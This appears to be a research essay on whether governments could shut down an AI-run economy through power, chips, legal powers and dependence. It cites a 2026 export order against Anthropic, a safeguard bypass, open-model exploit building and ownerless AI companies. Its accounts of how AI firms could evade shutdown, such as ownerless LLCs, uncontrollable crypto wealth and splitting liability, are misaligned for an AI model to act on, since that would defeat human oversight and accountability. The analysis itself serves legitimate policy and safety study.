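Leaving the grid makes a data centre dependent on fuel. Almost all planned on-site power plants would run on natural gas, which usually arrives by pipeline. Closing a valve would stop their turbines, engines and fuel cells once the gas left in the pipe ran out. Batteries could keep a site running only briefly. Those at Meta's planned site in Bowling Green, Ohio, will hold 678 MWh and deliver up to 339 MW, enough for two hours at full output. A site with diesel generators could continue until its tanks were empty.

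In July 2026 New Mexico's top land official used this kind of control over an AI site, though not for reasons of AI safety. The official rejected a gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, a campus of about 2.5 GW planned by Oracle and OpenAI. The whole site depended on that pipeline because the developers had decided to replace the turbines and diesel generators in their original design with gas-powered fuel cells. Axios reported that the decision could contribute to a years-long delay.

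A power plant is easier to stop before it opens. Microsoft's partner Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a gas plant at its data centre in New Jersey, and most of the computing power it has promised Microsoft depends on that plant. Permits are less effective against a company willing to act first and argue in court later. xAI has used dozens of gas turbines in Memphis since 2024, some without permits, and the legal disputes continue.

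Control over equipment also works slowly. Five manufacturers account for 94% of the on-site generating capacity that Thomas could identify, and buyers must wait until after 2029 for some new turbines. Governments could restrict sales of turbines, engines and transformers to slow expansion, and a site without spare parts would eventually break down, but neither would stop a working data centre the same week. Removing a data centre's main transformers would keep it off the grid for much longer than opening a breaker, since replacements often take a year or more to arrive, but the site would still have its own generators.

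The last resort is to send police and engineers to the site. If they can get inside, they can open the breakers, shut the fuel valves and disable the generators, no matter who supplies the power. A gigawatt campus cannot be moved or hidden, and today it has only fences and guards to protect it. Physical access would fail only at the late stage of Critch's story, when the companies' facilities are heavily defended.

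Control over fuel could disappear sooner, because solar panels need no fuel and a nuclear reactor can run for well over a year between refuellings. The company Fermi America plans four reactors for its off-grid campus in Texas, but they are years from getting permits, and the campus's first 2 GW will come entirely from gas. For the next several years, most sites that leave the grid will still depend on gas from a pipeline that someone else can shut off.

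### Which loss comes first

Cutting the power to data centres will probably become too damaging before it stops working. On-site plants supply only a few gigawatts today, and if S&P Global is right, the grid will still meet about three-quarters of new data-centre demand in 2030. Even sites that leave the grid will mostly depend on gas from outside. But data centres already run essential services alongside other work, and switching one off will do more harm as more hospitals, banks and water companies come to rely on it.

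Off-grid power suits training, which can survive an interruption, better than the everyday running of AI systems, where customers lose the service whenever the power fails. A remote campus that only trains models may be out of the utility's reach, but few people would suffer if police shut it down. The systems that manage companies, which a government would most need to stop in an automated economy, are more likely to run in data centres that stay on the grid. The utility can still cut the power to those data centres, but a great many people depend on the systems they run.

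Governments in some places could still lose legal authority first. Few officials anywhere have clear authority to cut a data centre's power because of what its software is doing, but this is an existing gap in the law that a legislature could fill. The DATA Act would remove an authority the federal government now has. This loss would occur on an exact date, whereas dependence grows slowly. A later Congress could restore the authority if it acted while people could still reach the fuel valves and the gates.

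## Computing hardware: when control of chips stops working

A data centre with its own gas plant still needs chips, and chips are harder to obtain than gas. AI runs on specialised processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Only a few companies can make them, and the biggest users install hundreds of thousands of them in buildings large enough to be visible in satellite images.

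Governments can use control of chips to stop new chips from reaching a buyer, shut down the sites where they know chips are running, or try to stop every copy of a particular AI model, wherever it runs. These powers weaken for different reasons and at different speeds.

### A supply chain with few makers

TSMC, whose factories are mostly in Taiwan, makes nearly all leading AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design their own chips and send the designs to TSMC. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive type that comes mostly from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that manufacturers use to etch the finest features.

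An embargo could start at any of these companies, but how soon it took effect would depend on which one. If TSMC refused AI designs, or the memory makers stopped deliveries, new chips would run out once buyers had used up what was in the pipeline. A ban on selling lithography machines would take far longer to have an effect, because the machines already in TSMC's factories would keep working. An embargo can also be more selective than a power cut, since TSMC could refuse to make AI chips and still make processors for phones.

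The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to a chip that Nvidia sold in China, and partly relaxed them later that year. Huawei, which the rules cut off from TSMC, now builds its chips through a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. An embargo that China did not join would not affect this small share.

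### The installed stock

An embargo affects only chips that suppliers have not yet delivered. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI notes that they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

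At this pace, most of the world's AI computing power is very new. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, so about 60% of the capacity at the end of that year had been added during it. An embargo would not shut down capacity already installed, so delaying one from the start of that year to the end would have left 2.6 times as much running. If capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, a government that waits two years to impose an embargo will freeze it at about six times its present size.

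A late embargo would still slow the growth of AI-run firms, perhaps a great deal, but it would not stop firms that already had the chips they needed. Those chips would eventually wear out, but probably not soon. Epoch AI found that developers typically publish the last frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) trained on a leading chip about four years after the chip's release. Developers stop training frontier models on old chips largely because they can buy better ones. Under an embargo, owners could not replace their chips with better ones, so they would have good reason to run the old ones until they failed. An embargo would therefore take several years to halt existing firms.

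### What governments know about where chips are

A government that wants faster results has to shut down chips that are already running, so it needs to know where they are. The largest sites are easy to find. Epoch AI's public map covered 86 sites in September 2026, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. Closing every site on the map would therefore leave more than half of the world's capacity running. Governments could learn more than the map shows by demanding customs, tax and electricity records.

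Most of these chips are within reach of the US government. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

Much less is known about chips whose owners have something to hide. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought into China chips with the combined computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s (a 2022 Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit). The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. Trade records suggest that Malaysia is one route. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

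US lawmakers have responded with the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make exporters track advanced chips after they leave the country. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported.

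The bill allows several methods of tracking. Inspectors could visit the buyer's site, the company could attest to where its chips are, or the chip could answer a signal, known as a ping. A ping puts an upper limit on the chip's distance because no signal travels faster than light. If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 km of that server. A smuggler can disconnect the chip, however. Officials would know from the missing reply that something was wrong, but not where the chip had gone.

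The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

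Tracking is not yet compulsory. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, listed the Chip Security Act among three bills likely to join the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills, apparently the same ones. If the March text survives, the Department of Commerce will have up to a year after the bill becomes law to require tracking. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that the text requires only "periodic" inspections, and that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand. Rehman has no legal training, but nuclear inspectors make surprise visits for the same reason.

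Even a strict version of the requirement would help only a little against an automated economy. It applies to chips that companies export or transfer abroad, which leaves out the large majority that went to American sites, and it concerns only whether someone has diverted a chip. Engineers have proposed chips that report what kind of work they are doing or stop working unless someone renews their licence, but the bill requires neither feature. Officials would know which building a chip was in, but they would still have to go there or cut the power to turn it off.

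### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Control over sites also weakens because the same work needs less hardware each year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the lowest price for which any model could reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for about 0.04 cents. Roodman and Bye calculate that the price fell 725-fold.

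That fall was unusually steep. Across all five tests, the price of a given score fell about 13-fold a year. It fell fastest when the score was new, by 75-fold a year. After two years, the decline had slowed to about fivefold a year.

Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up, so part of the fall in price may be lost profit rather than saved computing. Better chips explain very little of the fall. The computing a dollar buys doubles about every two and a half years, which would have cut the price of an exam question by only a third in 18 months. Much of the rest probably comes from better models and software, which developers could keep improving under an embargo with the chips they already had.

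Let S be the world's installed computing capacity and C the capacity that AI-run firms need for a particular task, such as managing a country's food supply without people. An embargo can prevent them from doing the task only while S is smaller than C. S is growing about 2.5-fold a year, so if C falls threefold a year, S/C grows 7.5-fold a year. If C fell as fast as Roodman and Bye's prices, S/C would grow more than 30-fold a year. Nobody has measured C for anything as complicated as a food supply, but even at the slower rate, if an estimate of C were ten times too low, S would overtake C little more than a year later than predicted.

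These figures cover the cost of running finished models and do not apply to training. A model such as Luna may be cheap to run because its developer spent heavily on training it. So a government could lose control over who uses an existing ability while still controlling who can create new ones.

More chip owners are nevertheless becoming able to train models on the scale of a few years ago, because there are more chips. Epoch AI estimates that a company with the equivalent of a million H100s could train dozens of models on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time. On that basis, the chips smuggled into China would be enough to train several, even by the lowest estimate.

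Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, even though the price of AI adjusted for quality had roughly halved in a year. Newer models reason at length before they answer, and the extra text cancelled out the lower price of each word. This is compatible with Roodman and Bye's result, because they looked for the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, while Zhu looked at what buyers pay for the models they choose. An economy run by AI may therefore need as many chips as ever, which would leave it vulnerable to the closure of large sites, even as the hardware needed for any single ability becomes small enough to hide.

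### Models that anyone can download

Hiding is unnecessary when a developer has published a model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and make up most of the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Anthropic could obey the US government's order in June because customers used its models through its own service. A developer that has published a model's weights can close its own service, but the downloaded copies will keep working.

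GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is a recent example. In October 2026 Epoch AI ranked it the best open-weight model at cyberattack and defence, about as good as the best closed models of six or seven months before. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test on isolated computers in which GLM-5.3 used published security fixes for Firefox to build working attacks on six recent versions that did not have those fixes yet. It did this without human help, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The researchers could not get the same result against Chrome.

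If a government decided that GLM-5.3 was too dangerous to use, it could order websites to remove the model file and cloud companies to stop running it, and most businesses would probably comply. But nobody could recall the copies on private machines or in other countries. Smaller models are even harder to control. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Officials would have to search people's homes to stop the use of such models.

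People lose the power to withdraw an open-weight model on the day its developer publishes it. If the model has a fault that takes months to show, they will discover it too late to withdraw the model, however quickly they respond. The same can happen with a closed model if someone steals its weights, though the developer may not know when the theft occurred.

Control of chips can still limit how much these copies do. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million AI agents at once if they used frontier models, or billions if they used efficient open ones. One copy on a home computer might run a small business, but a network of companies that does most of a country's production would need millions of agents, most of which would have to run in data centres. Closing the large data centres would not eliminate the model,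 but it could leave too little capacity to run the economy on it. That loss of capacity would also be the main drawback of closing them if people depended on that economy.

### Control of the frontier

Some of this evidence points towards a more hopeful conclusion. A given ability gets cheaper, but the most capable systems keep getting more expensive, and only a few organisations can afford them. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of running frontier models rises between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) reports that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The world's total computing power has grown more slowly, so the largest site holds a rising share of it.

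A rival without access to the best chips would struggle to keep up in secret. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing power of xAI's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If this pattern holds, a government could lose control over every existing AI capability and still prevent the next one by watching a few dozen buildings.

The argument is weaker because the frontier developers own or rent only part of the hardware that could do their kind of work. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably goes to other uses. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a twelfth of the 20.2 million that Cottier gives for the whole world three months later. A government that controlled only the leading developers would have to worry about what the big cloud companies did with the rest, although there are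 few of those companies too.

The larger difficulty is that an automated economy may not need frontier AI. In the Production Web, the management assistant has to run a company better than its managers do, and once people can download software that good, restrictions on better software will not take it away. Those restrictions could still matter a great deal, because a government that controlled frontier AI might prevent later upgrades to the assistant or keep more capable systems for its own defence.

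Officials would have to act quickly. If open models stay six or seven months behind the frontier, as they are in cyber capabilities, officials have about that long between when a dangerous ability first appears and when everyone can get it. The gap could widen if frontier work becomes too expensive for developers who give their models away, or if they stop publishing them. At present the gap is far shorter than the time Congress needs to pass a modest measure. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and it had still not become law 19 months later.

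## Law and property rights: when legal control stops working

Officials can often stop a company without waiting for Congress to pass a new law. Owners, regulators and judges already hold powers over every firm, and they can use some of them within hours. Each power works only if an identifiable person must obey the order and someone can enforce it if that person refuses. An automated economy could remove either condition.

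### The legal means of stopping a firm

Ownership is the most direct means of legal control. Shareholders elect a company's board, and the board can dismiss the managers without proving anything to a court. The other means involve the state.

| Legal means | What it does | Who has to obey |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Replaces the managers or closes the company | Managers and staff |
| Licence | Lets a regulator withdraw permission to operate | The company |
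| Injunction | Orders the company to do something or stop doing it | The company and its officers |
| Liability | Makes the company pay for the harm it causes | Whoever holds its money |
| Antitrust | Blocks a merger, bans a practice or breaks up the company | The company and its owners |
| Asset freeze | Forbids anyone to move the company's money | Banks and payment firms |
| Emergency or export-control order | Restricts a trade or a product at once | The company and its suppliers |

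If a company ignores an injunction, a judge can fine it and jail the officers responsible. If software ran the company and it had no human officers, there would be nobody to jail, and a fine would change what the software does only if its training gave it a reason to avoid losing money. For now this hardly matters, because every large company has human officers.

### The export controls of June 2026

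The US government used an export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026. On 9 June the company had released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from both models. Anthropic disabled the models for all customers, and ABC News reported the shutdown shortly after midnight in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

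The order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs an export licence. The Commerce Department often sends such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This one was unprecedentedly broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the Commerce Department to require a licence when a product might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

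Both grounds were open to challenge. The department had never before treated a model itself as a controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

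No court settled the matter. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, asked a federal judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

A second letter eased the controls on 26 June by letting a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company had by then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Commerce Secretary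 Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

The order took effect within hours, partly because no other department had to approve it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that such letters don't need other departments' approval, S&P Global reported. The order was also easy to enforce because it targeted a company with known executives, which obeyed even though it called the order a misunderstanding.

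The same power would have been much less effective against a less cooperative firm. The order barred foreigners, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not check nationality quickly. An AI-run company that could prove it served only Americans could have kept operating. A president's main emergency power to freeze assets is similarly limited, because it requires a foreign threat and covers only property in which foreigners have an interest. Two of the fastest legal powers in the United States are therefore poorly suited to controlling a domestic firm.

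The order also removed two products, but the ability that had alarmed officials remained available in other models. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same software flaws. Anthropic had an interest in that finding, but the finding is consistent with the evidence on how quickly abilities spread. The order may also have made future orders less effective abroad, because some European lawmakers called it a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to have its own AI.

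### Owners who cannot judge what they approve

Like Lutnick, a board that wants to dismiss its managing software can act on a suspicion, but it also needs something to replace the software.

In the Production Web scenario, worried board members can still vote but cannot tell how they should. Ordinary company law would not force them to find out. American courts rarely second-guess directors who acted honestly and informed themselves first, and directors mostly inform themselves by reading management's reports. If software runs the company and writes those reports, directors could meet their legal duty while approving plans that none of them understands.

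If the directors dismissed the software anyway, human replacements would be slower than the software managing competing firms, and shareholders who lost money could vote the directors out. Replacement software from another vendor might run on the same underlying model and share its faults. The board would keep its legal authority but lose the knowledge to use it well, and would then find it too expensive to use at all.

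Owners of today's AI-run businesses can still judge their performance and close them with little disruption. Since April 2026, an AI agent called Luna has managed Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, as an experiment. Luna sets prices, chooses stock and hires staff (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). Anyone can judge the shop by visiting it, and closing it would inconvenience few people.

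### Harm that a court does not recognise

When owners fail to act, the state can step in, but most of its powers require proof of a particular kind of harm. Critch's automated companies escape antitrust action under the consumer welfare standard, which US courts have applied to most cases since the late 1970s. They might also pass a stricter test, because there is no monopolist to break up among thousands of companies that each have a modest market share and compete hard on price.

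The consumer welfare standard is easier to change than Critch's story implies. The Sherman Act of 1890, the main antitrust statute, doesn't mention it. Judges adopted it, so judges or Congress could replace it. Other laws protect things besides low prices. A company that drains an aquifer or poisons the air can break water and pollution laws even if its customers are satisfied. Critch's story ends in disasters of this kind.

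These laws would mostly help late, though. While the companies are still buying land and building factories, nobody has yet suffered an injury they could sue over. To get an injunction, a private claimant must usually show that they face harm that money could not repair. If the economy drifts away from human interests while each firm obeys its instructions, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, claimants may also struggle to name a defendant. In terms of the timing condition, the legal process can't start until V, and proving the harm in court may push V close to L.

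Officials can act earlier under powers that require less proof, but they can also abuse those powers more easily. Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a problem. Just Security noted speculation that officials had singled the company out, since the Department of War had named it a supply-chain risk in February. A legislature that wants to act before it can prove harm has to accept some risk of abuse or find evidence that appears before the harm does.

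### Money that banks do not hold

Governments freeze a company's assets by giving orders to its bank, so a freeze works as long as the money passes through firms that obey. Some digital currencies have an issuer that can block an account. Bitcoin has no issuer, and any person or program that holds the secret key can spend the coins. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has used the example of a program that manages a network of vending machines and controls its own wealth in this way.

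The vending machines still need stock, electricity and a location. A government that cannot freeze the coins can forbid landlords and suppliers from accepting them, and most suppliers today would rather obey than lose their bank accounts. This pressure would weaken if the suppliers were also automated and did most of their business in the same currency.

Liability has a different weakness, which the economist Claudio Zucca describes in a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Companies run by AI cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide one business among many of them. If each of a thousand delivery robots belongs to its own company, the victim of a collision can claim only what that company owns. Minimum capital requirements for each company do little good when a business can be split this finely.

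Zucca adds that many such companies may run on the same model, so one defect can make them all cause harm at once. Insurers normally rely on accidents happening separately. The model's developer is best placed to fix the defect, but under current rules it pays for only a small part of the damage.

### Companies that move, and officials who want them

A company can also choose which government it registers with. LoPucki, a law professor, argues in *Algorithmic Entities* (2021) that software can lawfully control most types of company in most countries. Strict rules in one country achieve little on their own, because companies can move their registration quickly, governments compete to attract them, and officials often don't know who controls the companies they have registered.

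John Nay, who runs the company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, draw the opposite conclusion from the same mobility. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), they warn that a ban would drive AI-run companies offshore, beyond the reach of any court. They would rather give such companies a legal form, so that victims have someone to sue.

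This warning is most convincing for businesses that only trade or sell software. A manufacturer can register on a Caribbean island in an afternoon, but its factory stays under the same police and courts. Moving the factory takes years, and the host government can see it happening. For physical industry, competition between governments is a more serious problem than relocation, because a country that wants the next factory may relax its rules even if nobody threatens to move an existing one.

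Delaware has unusually strong reasons to please companies. Quinn reports that nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered there, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500. Norm Ai leads the partnership developing the state's framework for AI-run companies, and Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the committee that supervises them. The draft law would exempt many of the companies' records from freedom-of-information requests, and the committee's decisions from judicial review under the state's administrative procedures law. Outsiders would have few ways to find a mistake, and the official best placed to find one would be someone who had championed the scheme. None of this is evidence of wrongdoing, and states often consult an industry before regulating it.

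Regulators can come to depend on the AI systems they regulate without any lobbying. When the Commerce Department began restoring access to Mythos 5, it started with American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the shutdown had also weakened allies' cyber defences. The model had been out for only three days when the order came. An agency that had used such a system for years to read company accounts or look for fraud would need it most when investigating the system's developer.

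### Companies with no human owner

So far there has always been an owner, but Bayern has argued that existing American law lets software run a company without one. His method uses the limited liability company (LLC), whose founders can write most of its rules themselves in a private contract called an operating agreement.

Someone sets up an LLC whose operating agreement requires it to do whatever a given program decides, then gives up membership. The company still exists, with no members, and its agreement still binds it to follow the program. The program has no legal rights, but the company can own land, sign contracts and sue, so in practice the program can too.

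The first reply is that many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for some period, often 90 days. Bayern thinks founders can override this rule in some states through the operating agreement. Where they can't, two LLCs could own each other, so that each always has a member and neither has a human owner. Critics answer that legislators wrote these laws for people doing business together, and that judges would not read them as permitting a company without people. That prediction may well be right, but it doesn't show a flaw in Bayern's logic. On the other side, Nay argued in *Science* in 2023 that the law in several states does not plainly rule out a company run by software alone.

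LoPucki accepts much of Bayern's reasoning and finds it alarming. Algorithms could use a company's identity to trade and grow rich without anyone knowing that no human was in charge. LoPucki expects them to do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human to arrest helps most. It helps less in lawful business, because banks and large customers usually want to know who controls a company before they deal with it.

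Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft law, would create an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, managed by an AI agent but owned by a single member. It would require an applicant to swear that it can terminate the agent, to explain how it would quickly stop any unauthorised activity, and to accept the authority of Delaware's Court of Chancery. Officials could suspend an AIC or ask the court to dissolve it. The scheme is a trial that would end after 30 months. As of 19 November, nobody had introduced the bill.

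The draft therefore keeps someone who must obey, though only indirectly. The applicant becomes the AIC's member. It must be a Delaware company or similar body, not an individual, and it normally isn't liable for the AIC's debts. During the trial, the committee would check each application and the money behind it, which would limit the splitting that worries Zucca. A permanent law that let anyone register an AIC online would not include this check.

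For control of an automated economy, an owner who can't understand the business matters more than an absent one. Critch's companies all start with shareholders. If those shareholders approve whatever the software proposes, the companies behave much as Bayern's would, except that a judge could still order the shareholders to act.

### State bans on AI personhood

Several states have passed laws declaring that AI cannot be a legal person, meaning something that can hold its own rights and duties. Idaho passed the first in 2022, in a bill that also covered animals and environmental features. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and Tennessee had joined them by September 2026, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026).

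Other bills have stalled or are still waiting. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026), but Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) lists no action after 21 April. In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel announced a bill in September that would also stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal charges (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

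The four laws change little for now, because AI systems already had no rights. Their main effect is to prevent judges from granting any. They don't cover whether software can run a company, which is already a legal person, so they don't block Bayern's method. A bill in Ohio goes further and would forbid AI to own property or hold corporate office. Even under that bill, a human director could hold the office and sign whatever the software drafted.

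Researchers disagree about whether such bans help. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that giving AI almost any rights, including by allowing companies run only by machines, would lead step by step to human disempowerment. They want a human in control of every AI system, a register of these systems, and decisions that people can read in court. AI Frontiers opposes the bans and cites Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who think advanced AI systems would be easier to hold to account if they owned property and made contracts. An AI with goals needs money and computing power to pursue them, so a court could punish it by taking these away.

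That works only if the AI responds to the threat and remains poor enough for the court to carry it out. AI Frontiers concedes that a capable system might use property rights to gather wealth or political power at everyone else's expense. Rights also slow the state down, because each court challenge to a seizure would add to R. An owner can bring such a challenge, and an AI system with its own rights could do so faster and on a larger scale than any human litigant.

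### Whether legal control fails first

Legal control seems likely to fail before physical control. Antitrust law, liability and board oversight depend on people understanding what a company is doing, but someone can cut power to a data centre without understanding what it is running. A gigawatt data centre also can't be moved out of reach, whereas a company can change its name, country or owner in a day.

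Courts and police can act on buildings and people whatever form a company takes, which is a good answer to the fear of ownerless companies. American courts can proceed against property itself when the owner is unknown, as they do with smuggled goods, and a factory owned by an LLC with no members can still be located. A judge can also give orders to whoever maintains the factory, at least until robots do that work.

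But police need a warrant or some other legal authority to enter a data centre, and engineers who open a breaker without such authority may be committing a crime. Physical control therefore relies on at least one legal power, the government's command over its own police, engineers and soldiers. If the government loses that command, the breaker may still work, but nobody will open it on the public's behalf.

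People will probably lose the legal means to redirect a company before they lose the means to close it. Redirecting an automated food company requires a board or regulator that can tell a good plan from a bad one, while closing it requires only an order and an address. A government that could only close the company could not make it feed people differently, and people who would go hungry would have good reason to oppose a shutdown.

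Lost legal powers are easier to recover than most physical ones. Congress could replace the consumer-welfare standard or require every company to have a human director, and the change would apply to existing firms, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. An early failure of the law is therefore not in itself a point of no return, as long as legislators can still see what needs changing and the police still obey them.

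## Who depends on whom: human reliance on AI and AI reliance on humans

A government with clear legal authority and obedient police may still leave a data centre running, because people rely on the machines and would suffer if they stopped. AI-run firms also depend on people, as long as people mine the ore, repair the power lines and staff the chip factories. That dependence makes a shutdown last, since a firm that needs human electricians cannot reconnect itself.

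Humans and AI can each rely almost totally on the other at the same time. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, uses farming as an example in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Without people, tractors and harvesters would stand idle and farm output would fall by 100%. Without the machines, people would have to farm like medieval peasants, and yields would probably fall by well over 90%. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive. Cotra says a sector has reached "parity" when removing its AI systems would slow it more than removing all its people. People may still be indispensable for some tasks at that stage.

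### Reluctance to use a working switch

Safety engineers use a method called STAMP, with an associated hazard analysis called STPA, to find out why an operator who could have stopped an accident did not. It treats a system as a loop in which a controller gives an order, a device carries it out, and sensors report the result. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a loop in which people supervise a system that contains AI.

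In one of their scenarios, the controllers recognise that they should take the AI offline or restrict it, but are unwilling to. Their reasons may be economic, if the organisation earns its revenue through the system; operational, if essential services would fail; political, if powerful investors resist; or psychological, if the people in charge have staked their reputations on the project and find it hard to admit that it has gone wrong.

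Only the operational reason necessarily involves harm to the public. A director who fears embarrassment, or an investor who fears a loss, may keep a system running when the public would hardly notice its absence. A backup service would make a shutdown less harmful to patients or bank customers, but it would not reduce the investor's loss. Using a lever can therefore become too damaging for the person who holds it while it would still do little harm to anyone else.

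Barrett and colleagues also describe how safeguards weaken before anyone needs them. After some years without an accident, managers conclude that a restriction was unnecessary and relax it, though they may only have been lucky. Supervisors still picture the system as it was when they trained on it. Several of these weaknesses can build up unnoticed until one event exposes them all. Regular audits can find them earlier, but a complacent organisation has probably stopped doing them.

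The analysis covers a single loop with a human controller during normal operation. It leaves out groups of AI agents and the layers of management and regulation above the controller, both of which an automated economy would have. The list of scenarios is also incomplete by design, and the study does not estimate how often any of them occurs. The study is good evidence that reluctance is a distinct way for control to fail, but it does not show how common that failure will be.

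Sienicki and Sienicki treat dependence as one of six things that determine whether people can intervene. The others are whether people can locate the dangerous process, observe it, isolate it, find someone with authority to stop it, and fall back on something independent. The two authors don't combine the six into a formula or assign them probabilities. They point out that spare capacity has mixed effects. A second copy of a system can keep a hospital working during a shutdown, but if the fault is in the software, the second copy has it too.

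Services can fail together because they share a component, or one after another because each needs the last. Deliberately shutting down an AI model can cause both kinds of failure. If banks, hospitals and water companies all use the same model, withdrawing it interrupts all of them at once. If only the banks use it, water companies may still run into trouble when they cannot pay their suppliers. An official who looks at each service separately would underestimate the damage in both cases.

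### Lost skills

People who stop doing a job gradually forget how to do it, so a shutdown can become more damaging even if the machines take on no new work. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, built a mathematical model of this process. Human capability, H, and the share of work that people delegate to AI, D, both run from 0 to 1. Capability changes over time according to

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

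People learn at a rate set by α, but only through the share of work they still do themselves, 1 − D. They forget at a rate set by β, in proportion to the work they delegate. The small number ε, normally 0.01, lets a population relearn a skill it has lost completely. Delegation follows a second equation:

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD]

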